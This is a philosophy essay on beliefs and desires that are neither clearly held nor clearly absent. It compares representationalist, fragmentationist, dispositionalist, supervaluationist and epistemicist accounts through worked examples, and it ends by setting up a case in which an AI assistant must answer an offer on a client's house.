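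Representationalists explain Antonio differently. On their view, he believes in a higher power, and strong feelings support that belief when he is in church. It conflicts with what he accepts in the seminar room, where arguments sway him towards agnosticism or atheism. Geraldine could likewise have one stored belief that Adam smokes and another that he doesn't. This would explain why she is so hard on her friend's parenting. Talk of teenagers and drugs brings both beliefs to mind, the conflict is unpleasant, and criticising someone else relieves the discomfort without making her face the question about Adam.

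Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, rejects the idea of contradictory belief. He holds that nobody can have the whole pattern of dispositions for believing something and also for believing its opposite, just as nobody can be both a thorough extravert and a thorough introvert. He adds that saying a person believes both is hardly comprehensible until someone explains in which respects she acts on each, and that this explanation already describes her dispositions.

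An example from Elga and Rayo supports him. A witness to a crime confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups, but when she works with a police artist, she confidently produces a sketch of a fat man with no beard. A second witness does the reverse. We could say that both believe the culprit had a beard and also believe he did not, but that would miss how differently they behave at the police station. Calling them uncertain would be worse, since uncertain witnesses hesitate and neither of these does.

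The example shows that "she believes both" is incomplete, but not that it is false. A representationalist can add that one belief is available for recognising faces and the other for describing them, and could hope to explain why. Schwitzgebel agrees that explanations of this depth are valuable when available. He doubts that there is good evidence for an inner representation matching each belief, and compares the idea to insisting that every extravert must have an internal switch set to "E". He also maintains that "representation is not belief", though he allows that science might one day give good reason to attribute contradictory representations to someone.

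Part of this disagreement is about how to use the word "belief". As Schwitzgebel reports it, Mandelbaum holds that a person who hears "dogs are made of paper" comes to believe it even if she immediately rejects it as absurd, because her mind stores the representation and it starts to influence her thinking. If storage is enough for belief in this sense, finding a representation in Geraldine's mind that Adam smokes would not by itself show that she accepts it, because someone who had heard the rumour and dismissed it might have the same representation.

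Another problem is that if Antonio has contradictory beliefs, an inventory of his stored beliefs would show that he definitely believes in God and that he definitely believes the opposite. People who ask what Antonio "really" believes usually want to know which side he is on, and the inventory would not tell them.

### Separate streams of processing

Moore and Botterill think that Ben and Juliet may belong to a further category, in which a conscious belief conflicts with information that only unconscious processes can use. They give two possible explanations of why Ben drives towards the closed bridge. His old belief about the best route may still control what he does in the early morning, or he may be too groggy to access his new belief and fall back on habit. Only the first explanation requires Ben to have a false belief about the route.

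They cite blindsight to show that the mind processes information in separate streams. Patients with damage to the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can identify shapes there, respond appropriately to emotional faces and walk around obstacles. This is strong evidence that information can guide behaviour even when a person can't report it. It isn't evidence that Juliet's mind is divided in the same way, since she has no such injury and her bias concerns judgements about people.

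Moore and Botterill discuss the version of Juliet who says that all races are equally beautiful, and suggest that skin conductance measures or a timed association test might detect her other responses. The version in which she undervalues black students' intelligence is harder to fit into their scheme, because her bias affects how she marks essays, which takes conscious thought. Moore and Botterill also call the state that conflicts with her avowed view a belief or a "belief-like" state, without choosing between them. Juliet has contradictory beliefs if it is a belief, and is otherwise an egalitarian with bad reactions. A skin test could show that the state exists, but not which description to use.

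### Fragmented information

Other philosophers, drawing on work by David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker in the 1980s, think of people's beliefs as fragmented, with different bodies of information guiding them in different tasks. Elga and Rayo explain the idea with telephone books. In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized "reverse" phone books, which listed entries by number. These contained the same information as ordinary phone books, but they let a hacker quickly find out whose number he had. Human memory can work similarly. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she lives in apartment 23-H, but he cannot answer if someone asks who lives in 23-H.

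Elga and Rayo represent a person like Jack with an "access table", which lists the situations that call for a choice and the information available to the person in each. A table for Geraldine might look like this.

| Situation | Information available to guide her |
|---|---|
| Her friend talks about teenagers and drugs | Adam does not smoke marijuana |
| Her husband says he is worried | Adam does not smoke marijuana |
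| Adam comes home late with bloodshot eyes | Adam smokes marijuana |
| Her therapist asks about Adam | Varies with her mood |

From the table and her desires, we can predict what it would be rational for her to do. For example, if she wants Adam to stop using drugs, we can predict that she will confront him at midnight but see no reason to look for a counsellor after lunch. The table also specifies which situations make her information available to her and which don't, which Rowbottom's account left out.

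The last row raises a difficulty, because one could divide it into a row for each mood, and then divide the moods further, until the table just listed everything Geraldine would do. Elga and Rayo reply that the rows of a good table should be fine enough to account for as many of her rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough to describe them systematically. They leave open whether one table is objectively correct for each person or whether theorists should choose whichever table proves most fruitful. If theorists should choose, two of them could draw up different tables for Geraldine without either being wrong about her.

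Access tables don't reveal a hidden belief either. Elga and Rayo consider but decline to adopt the rule that a person believes whatever appears in any row of her table. They prefer a rough guide based on Schwitzgebel's account, on which ascribing a belief is appropriate if the table predicts enough of the dispositions that go with it. They also leave open what mechanism lies behind the table, so creatures with completely different brains could share the same one. Other fragmentationists, including Mandelbaum, take a more committed view and look to cognitive science for the divisions in the mind. If those divisions exist, there is more to discover about Geraldine than her table contains.

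There is good evidence that people can have information for one task and lack it for another. Elga and Rayo describe a patient with visual agnosia who could neither state the angle of a slot nor turn a card to match it, but could post the card through the slot without error. Healthy people show something similar. Cyclists typically begin a right turn by steering slightly left, though few can explain this and most will tell you the opposite. But limited access doesn't always mean beliefs are divided. Most readers know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, yet need a while to think of an English word ending in "mt". They may just need time to search, and *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from explanations based on such limits.

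The approach also works less well for desires. An access table lists information and takes the person's desires as given, but the woman with mixed reactions to ice cream doesn't lack information about it. A similar table for her desires would have nothing systematic in its left-hand column, because nothing explains why she loves ice cream on one occasion and not on another.

### Tumulty's case for indeterminate ascriptions

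Tumulty agrees that many ascriptions are plainly true and that a hidden conflict explains some mismatches, but she denies that it explains all of them. She argues against what she calls the Determinacy View, which holds that there is always a definite answer about what a person believes, and that some other definite state accounts for any behaviour that doesn't fit. Supporters of this view disagree about Juliet. Some think she has both an egalitarian and a racist belief. Others think she has only the egalitarian one, and that it competes with something like a fear or an "alief", Tamar Gendler's term for an automatic, associative state that can produce behaviour without being a belief. One could also hold that she has only the racist belief, and that something else explains her speeches about equality.

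Tumulty argues against all of these with the version of Frances who forgot. If we say that Frances no longer believes Harry's birthday is on 13 April, we put her in the same position as a new colleague of Harry's who has never wondered about his birthday, unless she has some other date in mind, which would make her mistaken rather than forgetful. A disposition to form the belief doesn't distinguish her from the colleague, because he could form it too if he had evidence, such as Harry's word or his personnel file. But Frances might only need to see cakes in a bakery window. The cakes are no evidence about Harry, so she must be recalling the date rather than learning it.

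If Frances does believe that today is Harry's birthday, Tumulty thinks a supporter of the Determinacy View must find another state to explain why she did nothing. If its content is that today is not Harry's birthday, Frances is again mistaken and not just forgetful. If its content is that Harry isn't important, she forgot because she had already judged him unimportant. But people sometimes forget things that matter to them without having made any such judgement. Tumulty concludes that it is better to say that Frances isn't fully acting as a believer would, and to leave the ascription without a definite truth value. Failing to be in one state doesn't always mean being in another. Tumulty points out that a person who can't quite carry the tune of "Tea for Two" need not be singing some other song.

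This last point is convincing, but the argument about Frances leaves out a possibility that Moore and Botterill describe. Overwork might prevent Frances from retrieving a belief that she still has, and overwork has no content about Harry. Tumulty considers the reply that the date just never occurred to Frances, but objects that anyone who says this must also explain why it didn't occur to her and why her inaction isn't evidence that she lacks the belief. An account of how stress interferes with memory could explain both, if there were independent reason to think the memory was intact. The argument therefore works better against those who explain every mismatch by a conflicting state than against those who think a stored belief can be temporarily inaccessible.

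Tumulty's other reason is that people ascribe beliefs and desires to influence one another as well as to describe one another. A man might tell his wife "You really want to quit smoking" while she searches her bag for a cigarette, hoping to help her live up to it. A friend who tells Juliet that she believes the races are unequal may be trying to shock her into changing. On the Determinacy View, many of these statements are false by standards the speakers know, so it is puzzling that people keep making them. Tumulty thinks they can be appropriate without being true or false, especially when the person is on her way to making them true.

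I would be too quick to infer from this that such statements actually lack a truth value.

People often tell one another useful falsehoods, as when a parent assures a terrified child that he isn't scared. Tumulty's remark about change is more persuasive. If Juliet gradually rids herself of her bias, a supporter of the Determinacy View must say that "Juliet believes the races are equal" goes from false to true at some specific point. Some philosophers accept such unknowable points for all vague words, but it is hard to see what would determine where that point falls in Juliet's case.

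Tumulty also considers whether these people might switch from one full belief to another when their context changes. She accepts that this happens, and Antonio may be an example if his feelings, decisions and inferences all match in each setting. Then there is no mismatch to explain, even if we think he ought to make up his mind. But some attitudes make little sense if someone holds them only in certain contexts. If someone seemed to believe in some settings but not others that milk from shops is usually safe to drink, we would wonder whether she understood what "usually" meant. Geraldine's case is also hard to explain this way, because she might tell her therapist one thing and then take it back in the same room.

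### Half-lost memories

Representationalists may have in-between cases of their own, including a kind unrelated to how beliefs are stored. Moore and Botterill mention a person who notices a few drops of water falling and doesn't know whether this counts as rain. It may be unclear whether he believes it is raining, but only because "rain" is vague.

Fading memories raise a more serious problem. Schwitzgebel asks what it would mean for a representation to be "half-stored". In an example much like Konstantin's, he gradually forgot the surname Guericke. Suppose that at some stage he remembered only that the name began with G and sounded German. He would reject "Smith" at once but might hesitate between "Guericke" and "Gerhardt". He would have some of the information, but it isn't clear that he would still have a representation of the man's name. If a memory depends on many connections in the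 brain that weaken at different rates, there may be no moment when the representation disappears. This also weakens Moore and Botterill's inference about Konstantin, because a remnant of a memory might be enough to pick a name out of a list.

Rowbottom remarks in a note that one representation can be better or worse than another. For example, an impressionist painting of the Houses of Parliament is less accurate than a wooden scale model. But the whole painting is there, whereas a half-lost memory is more like a painting that is flaking off its canvas.

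Schwitzgebel concedes that representationalists can allow some exceptions to Discreteness, since few borders in nature are sharp, but he says they must treat the exceptions as brief or rare. Yet a name can take decades to fade from memory, and forgetting is common. Even so, representationalists could accept many borderline cases and still hold that beliefs are stored representations. Tumulty (2012), in *Delusions and Not-Quite-Beliefs*, points out that any theory with several criteria for belief can produce indeterminate cases, because a person may meet only some of the criteria. Representationalists usually require a belief to be both stored and available for reasoning, and availability comes in degrees. Rowbottom (2021), in *How can representationalism accommodate degrees of belief?*, goes further and proposes a "dispositional representationalism", which appeals directly to dispositions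 to explain how beliefs can come in degrees.

Geraldine's case is still different from Konstantin's. She may remember everything relevant to the question, including the bloodshot eyes. A representationalist who wanted to call her an in-between case would have to argue that neither of her conflicting representations is available widely enough to count clearly as a belief.

### What further inquiry could find

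The four approaches lead to different expectations about what an investigator could learn about Geraldine.

| Approach | What an investigator could find | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting degrees of belief (Rowbottom) | How confident she is in each situation, perhaps from the bets she would accept | Whether any one of these figures represents what she believes overall |
| Stored representations (Moore and Botterill) | Whether she has stored that Adam smokes, that he doesn't, or both, and what blocks her access | Which to go by if she has stored both, and whether unconscious information counts as belief |
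| Access tables (Elga and Rayo) | Which information guides her in which tasks | How finely to divide the tasks, and what mechanism is responsible |
| In-between belief (Schwitzgebel, Tumulty) | More about her dispositions and their causes | Nothing further about whether she believes it |

The approaches differ most if the investigator finds only one stored representation. Suppose Geraldine's mind contains the representation that Adam smokes and nothing to the contrary, and her denials come from a long habit of defending him. A representationalist could reasonably conclude that she has believed all along that he smokes. Schwitzgebel could reply that the finding explains her mixed dispositions but doesn't make them any less mixed. Crane and Farkas (2026), in *Lack of Attitude*, treat belief ascriptions as useful models of unconscious dispositions, not as reports of robust and lasting states.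 On their view, the discovery might help people choose a better model of Geraldine, but it would not uncover a belief of the kind representationalists have in mind.

Schwitzgebel's position is less fixed than the "no further facts" argument suggests. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, he writes that he would abandon dispositionalism if scientists could identify the structure a person has when she believes, for example, that her daughter is at school. His confidence that nothing else could settle Geraldine's case therefore depends partly on his doubts about the present state of cognitive science. He is also sceptical of the obvious tests. Researchers could compare how quickly people answer different questions, on the assumption that retrieving a stored belief takes less time than working something out. But it would be hard to separate retrieval time from the time people need to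 understand the words and from the effects of other sources of difficulty.

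## Vagueness and supervaluationism applied to belief and desire

Geraldine sincerely denies that her son Adam smokes marijuana but often reacts to him as if he does. Suppose an investigator has learned everything about her and still can't say whether she believes that he smokes it. The investigator might report that she doesn't believe it, but doesn't fail to believe it either. Taken literally, this is a contradiction, because failing to believe something is just not believing it. If B stands for "Geraldine believes that Adam smokes marijuana", the report has the form "not B, and not not B". In classical logic, the double negation cancels out, which leaves "not B, and B".

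Schwitzgebel avoids the contradiction by saying only that it is "not quite right" to ascribe the belief or to deny it. In a footnote to his 2010 paper, he explains that he chooses whichever logic suits the subject. For in-between cases, he finds it convenient to give up the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement of the form "B or not B" is true. But he tries not to make his argument depend on giving up this law, and he invites readers who want to keep two truth values to translate the argument into their own terms. Several translations are possible, and they differ on what is true of Geraldine.

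### Four readings of "neither"

One option is to give B a third status, neither true nor false. Tumulty takes this view of general statements about what Juliet, the professor with biased reactions, believes about race. But a third status alone doesn't make the investigator's report true. If B is neither true nor false, then on the usual way of extending the logic "not B" isn't true either, so the report joins two untrue statements. The investigator must be using "not" to reject a sentence without asserting its opposite, as people do when they say "It's not warm, it's boiling". Braun and Sider (2007), in *Vague, So Untrue*, suggest that a speaker may be doing something like this when saying that five piled stones are not a heap, and not not a heap either.

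The investigator could also mean that the matter is indeterminate. The report then becomes "it is not determinately the case that B, and not determinately the case that not B". This is no more contradictory than saying that it isn't certain to rain and isn't certain to stay dry. Schwitzgebel thinks this is a natural way to talk about borderline cases, but it needs an account of what "determinately" means.

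Or the answer might depend on context, as it did when Joe had Budweiser in his fridge but didn't think of it as beer. Geraldine's husband and her therapist might give different answers about her and both be right, because they have different reasons for asking. Context explains many disagreements, but it doesn't remove every borderline case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a man can be tall for one group and not for another, but "tall for an eighteenth-century French man" still has borderline cases. Even if we know that the therapist wants a general summary of Geraldine's outlook, we still won't know whether to say yes or no.

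Finally, the investigator cannot say whether B is true or false, so B differs from a statement that is plainly true or plainly false but unhelpful to say. Someone who has read every book on a shelf misleads a friend by saying that she has read some of them, but if the friend asks whether that was true, she can say yes. Epistemicists, who think that vague words have sharp but unknowable boundaries, would say that B is either true or false but nobody can find out which.

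### Making a vague statement precise

Supervaluationism offers an account of "determinately". Bas van Fraassen developed the technique in the 1960s for sentences with names that refer to nothing, such as "Pegasus". *Vagueness, truth and logic* (Fine, 1975) is the classic application to vagueness, although the Stanford Encyclopedia traces a first version to Henry Mehlberg in 1958.

Fine first considered the simpler idea of extending truth tables, which calculate the value of a compound statement from the values of its parts, to borderline statements. He argued that this fails because of penumbral connections, which are logical links between borderline statements. If a patch is on the border between red and orange, "it is red" and "it is orange" are both borderline. "It is red and it is orange" still seems false, because the two words exclude each other, but "it is red and it is red" seems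 as borderline as "it is red". Both compounds join two borderline statements with "and", so a truth table must give them the same value.

Supervaluationists instead consider all the acceptable ways of making the language precise, called sharpenings. On each sharpening, every statement is either true or false, and classical logic applies. Williams excludes sharpenings that get clear cases wrong, and those that count a borderline patch as red while counting an even redder one as not red. A statement is determinately true if it is true on every acceptable sharpening, determinately false if it is false on every acceptable sharpening, and otherwise indeterminate.

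Williams also uses the sharpenings to define a degree of truth, or of determinacy for readers who dislike the first name. For a statement p,

k(p) = (number of sharpenings in S on which p is true) ÷ (number of sharpenings in S).

A determinately true statement has degree 1 and a determinately false one has degree 0. S is normally infinite, so counting doesn't work, and we need a measure that gives each group of sharpenings a share of the total.

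### Geraldine on three sharpenings

Suppose, for simplicity, that there are exactly three acceptable ways of making "believes" precise, called sharpenings. The first gives most weight to a person's reactions, meaning her fears, suspicions and unprompted inferences. On this sharpening, Geraldine believes that Adam smokes marijuana. The second gives most weight to what she sincerely tells her family and friends, so she believes that he doesn't. The third requires a close match to the whole dispositional stereotype for a belief. Geraldine fully matches neither stereotype, so she believes neither that he smokes nor that he doesn't. Let D stand for "Geraldine believes that Adam does not smoke marijuana", or "she disbelieves it" for short.

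| Statement | Reactions | Avowals | Strict match | Status | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She believes it (B) | true | false | false | indeterminate | 1/3 |
| She disbelieves it (D) | false | true | false | indeterminate | 1/3 |
| She believes it or does not believe it (B or not B) | true | true | true | determinately true | 1 |
| She believes it or disbelieves it (B or D) | true | true | false | indeterminate | 2/3 |
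| She believes it and disbelieves it (B and D) | false | false | false | determinately false | 0 |

People easily confuse "she believes it or does not believe it" with "she believes it or disbelieves it". A stranger who has never heard of Adam neither believes that he smokes nor believes that he doesn't, so "believes or disbelieves" is false of the stranger on every sharpening. For Geraldine it is indeterminate, because she believes that Adam smokes on one of the three sharpenings, believes that he doesn't on another, and has neither belief on the third. Friends who say that she "has no view" about Adam are therefore not clearly right, even though she does not determinately hold either belief.

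The investigator's original report, "not B, and not not B", is false on all three sharpenings. A supervaluationist must therefore take it to mean that B is neither determinately true nor determinately false, which is correct.

The degrees behave like probabilities. The degree of "B or D" is the degree of B plus the degree of D minus the degree of "B and D", or 1/3 + 1/3 − 0 = 2/3. But the degrees also depend on how one divides up the sharpenings. Suppose someone splits the sharpening that favours reactions into two, one stressing feelings and the other stressing inferences, and Geraldine believes that Adam smokes on both. The degree of B rises from 1/3 to 1/2, although nothing about Geraldine has changed and every entry in the "status" column stays the same. So the fractions mean little without a reason for how the sharpenings are weighted. Equal weights are not obviously right. Schwitzgebel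 says that if he had to choose, he would be inclined to ascribe the racist belief to Juliet, because it better captures her everyday behaviour.

A rival theory, subvaluationism, uses the same sharpenings but counts a statement as true if it is true on at least one, and false if it is false on at least one. B is then both true and false. "B and not B" is still not true on any sharpening, so a subvaluationist can say that Geraldine believes it, and can say that she doesn't, but cannot join the two with "and". This fits people who answer "yes and no". The Stanford Encyclopedia reports experiments suggesting that people say "both" about borderline cases as readily as "neither", so supervaluationism has no clear advantage in matching ordinary speech.

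### Which sharpenings are acceptable

The results in the table depend on which sharpenings one admits. Philosophers who think that people like Juliet definitely have one belief or the other can be read as admitting only one. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler favour something close to the sharpening based on avowals, since they connect belief with thoughtful, reasoned responses. Zimmerman points out that when an absent-minded person walks over to where the bin used to be, it would be silly to call him ignorant or argue with him. Schwitzgebel replies that other reactions to such a person do fit a false belief. For example, we can criticise Ben, who forgets that his bridge is closed, for stupidly thinking it was open, and it makes sense to remind him of the evidence.

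Gendler argues that beliefs respond to evidence, whereas automatic responses change only through habit. But when Schwitzgebel starts parking in a new place, the direction he sets off in from his office may change at once, without conscious thought. And Juliet might be slow to revise her considered view of race if the evidence turned against it, because that view is part of her politics. These examples make it hard to exclude automatic responses from belief on the ground that they ignore evidence, though they don't show that such responses are like considered views.

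David Hunter favours something closer to the sharpening based on reactions. He allows for "alienated" beliefs, which the believer judges to be false. On his view, Kaipeng, the Stoic who trembles on the battlefield, believes that death is bad. It would be strange for Kaipeng to say "I believe that death is bad, but that belief is false", though he might still have the belief. Schwitzgebel has a better objection, based on Hunter's own definition of belief as being disposed to act and react in ways that would serve one's goals if the belief were true. Schwitzgebel argues that judging a claim to be false is itself a way of not treating it as true, so nobody can fully have an alienated belief.

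Each side has reasons for giving more weight to one group of dispositions, but neither has shown that the other group is irrelevant. This is a good reason to admit both sharpenings.

Brie Gertler, as Schwitzgebel interprets her, thinks that either group is enough for belief. If we counted this as a fourth sharpening, then on that sharpening alone Geraldine would both believe and disbelieve that Adam smokes, and "B and D" would be indeterminate instead of determinately false. Schwitzgebel would reject it because he holds that nobody can match both stereotypes at once. But he acknowledges that this argument risks begging the question, since it relies on his own account of belief. So "B and D" is determinately false only if one already accepts something like that account.

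### What supervaluationists say about truth

Suppose Juliet loses her bias gradually over 1,000 days. On each sharpening, there is a first day on which she believes that all races are equally intelligent, but which day that is depends on the sharpening. "There was a first day on which she believed it" is therefore determinately true, even though no day was determinately the first. Critics find this evasive, because supervaluationists assert that there was a first day but say they don't mean there was a sharp threshold.

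Many supervaluationists identify truth with truth on every sharpening, so that indeterminate statements are neither true nor false. This creates a problem for the ordinary principle that a statement is true if and only if things are as it says:

1. "Geraldine believes it" is true if and only if she believes it.
2. "Geraldine does not believe it" is true if and only if she does not believe it.
3. Either she believes it or she does not.
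4. So one of the two statements is true.

Supervaluationists accept the third step, since it holds on every sharpening. They must then either reject one of the first two steps or accept that one of the statements is true, which leaves no third status. They also have to give up some familiar forms of reasoning, including proof by contradiction in its usual form, because showing that a statement isn't true no longer shows that it is false.

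*Classicism and Indeterminacy* (Williams 2011) explores a version of supervaluationism in which one sharpening is correct, but it is indeterminate which. "Geraldine believes that Adam smokes" is therefore either true or false, but it is indeterminate which. A statement that is true on every sharpening is determinately true, which is a stronger condition than being true. This version keeps all of classical logic, including proof by contradiction.

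Braun and Sider, by contrast, hold that a sentence needs a unique meaning to be true or false, and that vague sentences have many candidate meanings but no unique one. So "Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge" isn't strictly true, even though Joe has all the right dispositions. It is "approximately true", meaning true on all of its legitimate interpretations, and people can usually ignore the vagueness without harm. They can't ignore it in Geraldine's case, because the sentence about her belief is true on some legitimate interpretations and false on others.

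These theories give different accounts of truth, but they can all use the table because they agree about which statements hold on every sharpening. How we describe Geraldine depends more on which sharpenings we accept than on which of the theories we call supervaluationism.

### A boundary that nobody can find

Epistemicists keep all of classical logic and explain vagueness as ignorance. On their view, "believes" has an exact boundary, and Geraldine is on one side of it. If she only just counts as believing that her son smokes, a woman very slightly less suspicious of her son would not believe it.

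The best-known epistemicist, Timothy Williamson, explains why nobody could discover this. He thinks the boundary depends on how a great many people use the word, in a way as hard to predict as the weather months ahead. He also holds that knowledge requires a margin for error. We could know that Geraldine believes it only if she were far enough from the boundary that people very slightly different from her would believe it too. Otherwise we would be right only by luck.

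This differs from the view that Geraldine has a hidden belief stored in her brain. An epistemicist who knew everything about her brain, feelings and behaviour still would not know whether to call her a believer, because they would not know exactly what "believes" applies to. An epistemicist can therefore agree with Schwitzgebel that there are no further facts about her dispositions to report, while insisting that B is true or false. Williamson also suggests that a statement is false if nothing makes it true. If neither Geraldine's reactions nor her denials are enough to make either belief attribution true, she would lack both beliefs, though nobody could know this.

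Many philosophers find it incredible that rough usage could fix an exact boundary. Hartry Field adds that a rational man can't be afraid that he has just crossed the threshold into being old. Similarly, Geraldine's husband might fear that Adam smokes, but he would hardly fear that his wife had just crossed the threshold into belief. Epistemicists can reply that if someone bets against each of Juliet's 1,000 days being the first on which she believed, and there was a first day, one of those bets must lose. It is therefore reasonable to give each day a tiny probability. But this reply assumes that the bets have definite outcomes, which their opponents deny.

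Williams argues that his version of supervaluationism leads to different degrees of confidence than epistemicism does. He uses the example of a coloured patch hidden in a bag, but an example about belief works the same way. A therapist picks one of two anonymous files at random. One describes a mother who definitely believes her son smokes, and the other describes Geraldine. The two views differ on how confident the therapist should be that the mother in the file she picked believes her son smokes.

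An epistemicist who thinks Geraldine equally likely to be on either side of the boundary would set the therapist's confidence at 0.75, which is 0.5 for the definite believer plus half of the remaining 0.5 for Geraldine. On Williams's view, the therapist's confidence should be 1 on the sharpenings where Geraldine believes it and 0.5 on the others. Since 0.75 is not correct on any sharpening, it is determinately wrong. Most people would expect a compromise, so some readers will count this result against the theory. But it does show that calling Geraldine's belief indeterminate differs from saying that nobody knows what she believes.

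### Degrees of truth

Other theorists replace true and false with a scale from 0 to 1. Under the most common rules, "not p" has the value 1 minus the value of p, "p and q" has the lower of the values of p and q, and "p or q" has the higher. This may seem like a natural way to describe someone who partly matches a stereotype. The number would measure how far Geraldine counts as believing that Adam smokes, which is different from how confident she is that he does.

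The rules give poor results for compound statements. If B and D each have the value 0.5, then "she believes it and disbelieves it", "she believes it and does not believe it" and "she believes it or disbelieves it" all have the value 0.5, although the last seems safer to say than either of its halves. This is Fine's problem about red and orange again, because the rules calculate a compound's value from the values of its parts, regardless of how the parts are connected. The degree formula for sharpenings avoids the problem because it counts the sharpenings on which the whole compound is true.

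Mark Sainsbury objects that using infinitely many exact values just multiplies the sharp lines that people wanted to avoid: "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". A defender can answer that a many-sided polygon resembles a circle better than a triangle does, even though a circle has no straight sides. Similarly, the numbers might be a useful model even if nothing about Geraldine makes 0.5 correct and 0.51 incorrect.

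A single degree of truth, like a single degree of confidence, also hides differences between people. Geraldine and a man who has half forgotten a name might both score 0.5, although she has conflicting reactions and he only needs prompting. The sharpenings do better because we can say on which of them Geraldine counts as a believer, and why.

### Borderline cases of being in between

The boundaries of an in-between category can themselves be vague, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. For example, people are as unsure when twilight begins as they are when day ends. Schwitzgebel expects belief to have this kind of vagueness too. He suggests that readers who want only two truth values could call B true when Geraldine determinately believes it and false in every other case, including in-between ones. But he warns that they would soon meet people somewhere between determinately believing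 something and in-between believing it.

It is vague which sharpenings of "believes" are acceptable. One sharpening requires a close match to the whole stereotype. If that is too strict to be a reasonable reading of the word, we should exclude it, and "she believes it or disbelieves it" becomes determinately true. If it is acceptable, the statement is indeterminate. If there is no fact about whether it is acceptable, it is indeterminate whether the statement is indeterminate. Likewise, if Gertler's standard is a borderline case of an acceptable sharpening, it is indeterminate whether "she believes it and disbelieves it" is indeterminate.

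One might object that "the set of acceptable sharpenings" already draws a sharp line, because any sharpening is either in the set or outside it. Braun and Sider answer a similar objection to their own theory by saying that "legitimate disambiguation", their term for an acceptable reading, is as vague as "red". The theory then describes vagueness in vague language. This is coherent, but it means that no version of the table can be final.

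Some philosophers doubt that higher-order vagueness is real, since people don't talk about borderline cases of borderline cases. Its defenders reply that people also rarely say "I know that I know that I know", which is confusing but meaningful. For attitudes, the defenders have the stronger case. If Geraldine's denials slowly became rarer, it would be hard to name the week in which she stopped being a borderline case and became a believer.

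Fine himself has moved away from supervaluationism, and in work published in 2020 he argues that vagueness belongs to a range of cases, never to a single case. On this view, we could say that "believes" has no sharp boundary in a series of mothers running from the trusting to the certain, but not that Geraldine on her own is a borderline case. This would be a serious objection to the idea of an in-between person. But Fine's view is more convincing for a smooth series, such as men with gradually less hair, than for cases where different criteria conflict, such as the two-headed man who loses one head. Geraldine resembles the two-headed man because her reactions and her denials point to opposite answers, which makes her puzzling even without other mothers to compare her with.

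### Mixed desires

Sharpenings also apply to the woman who sometimes enjoys ice cream and sometimes detests it. Suppose she enjoys it slightly more often than not, but her disgust is much stronger than her pleasure. She likes ice cream if frequency matters most, but dislikes it if strength of feeling matters most. If liking requires fairly steady enjoyment and disliking requires fairly steady disgust, she does neither. "She likes it or dislikes it" is therefore indeterminate, as "believes or disbelieves" was for Geraldine.

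On Schwitzgebel's account, a penumbral connection rules out believing both of two opposites, but no such connection holds for wanting in the ordinary sense. A woman on a diet can definitely want a dessert because it is delicious and definitely want not to eat it because of her health, so "she wants it and wants not to have it" may be true on every sharpening. The connection does hold if "wants" means "wants on balance", because nobody can prefer on balance both to eat the dessert and to leave it.

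Having two conflicting desires therefore differs from having one in-between desire. The dieter may know exactly what she wants on balance and feel some regret about it, while the woman with the ice cream may have no reasons to weigh on either side and no settled tendency to choose.

### What the attitude is about

Sometimes it is clear that a person has an attitude, but not exactly what its content is. We can say that the man who notices a few drops of water believes a few drops are falling, and avoid asking whether he believes that it is raining. Such rewording doesn't help with Geraldine. Replacing "smokes marijuana" with "smokes marijuana at least once a week" makes the content more precise, but her reactions still conflict with her denials.

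Williams separates the two problems completely with an artificial example in which the word "hails" is indeterminate between "heads" and "tails". On either meaning, someone about to flip a fair coin should be exactly half-confident that it will land hails. Her degree of confidence is therefore determinate, even though what she is half-confident of is indeterminate.

A more realistic case is the child who has learned that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, without knowing who the Pilgrims were. Schwitzgebel notes that she would not conclude that Europeans landed there and may imagine the scene wrongly. Unlike Geraldine, she is not in two minds. She definitely believes that some people whom her book calls "Pilgrims" landed there in 1620. It is unclear whether she understands enough to have the belief that her teacher would express in the same words. She has that belief on sharpenings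 that require only recognising the name, but not on those that require knowing roughly who the Pilgrims were.

Whole communities can be in a similar position. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* asks whether "heavier than", as people used it before Newton, stood for having greater mass or greater weight. People had not yet distinguished mass from weight, but they could be completely confident that a rock was heavier than a feather even if nothing settled which relation they meant.

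Supervaluationists disagree about how to describe vague contents. According to *Supervaluational propositional content*, their leading works contain support for saying that "Harry is bald" expresses one proposition, many, none, or an indeterminate number. Williams assumes that people can believe vague propositions, but mentions an alternative on which every proposition is precise and it is indeterminate which ones a person believes.

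*Vagueness and Indirect Discourse* discusses an argument by Stephen Schiffer that challenges this alternative. In the report "Al said that Ben was there", "there" indicates no exact region. If each sharpening replaces "there" with a precise region, the report seems to be determinately true only if Al said, of every one of those regions, that Ben was in it, but Al said nothing so exact. A supervaluationist can reply that "said" is also vague, and that each sharpening has to make both words precise together, so that Al counts as having said different things on different sharpenings. The same reply is available for "believes" and "wants". This reply works, but it means that one can't first fix the content of an attitude and then ask separately whether the person has it.

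A report of a desire may also leave out conditions that the person definitely has in mind. Philosophers of language have argued over the example of Fiona, who wants to catch a fish that she can eat for dinner. The report "Fiona wants to catch a fish" is true, but a poisoned minnow would not give her what she wants. Some conclude that her desire is more specific than the report. Others reply that the minnow does satisfy her desire to catch a fish and only disappoints her in other ways. On both views, she definitely wants an edible fish, which the report leaves out.

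*Desire and Satisfaction* considers another kind of unstated condition. Tom wants to eat, but he loses the desire and goes to bed without eating. It seems wrong to say that his desire was frustrated, but it would have been if he had simply desired to eat. One explanation is that he wanted to eat only if he still felt like it when the time came.

Conditions like these are often definite, and Fiona could state hers if someone asked. But they won't cover every case. If she catches a fish big enough for half a meal, she may have no tendency to treat it as a success or as a failure. Then a more detailed report could include everything she definitely wants and still leave open whether this fish satisfies her desire.

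## How unsettled attitudes affect the specification of values

Suppose Ines says she wants to sell the family house, and she means it. She has put it on the market three times and withdrawn it each time, although the price was always fair. She feels relieved when a buyer drops out, but she envies neighbours who sell up and move away. An investigator has looked for ordinary explanations, such as a dispute with her children or the hope of a better price, and found none. Her AI assistant manages her affairs and can sign contracts for her. A buyer now offers $500,000, and the assistant has to reply.

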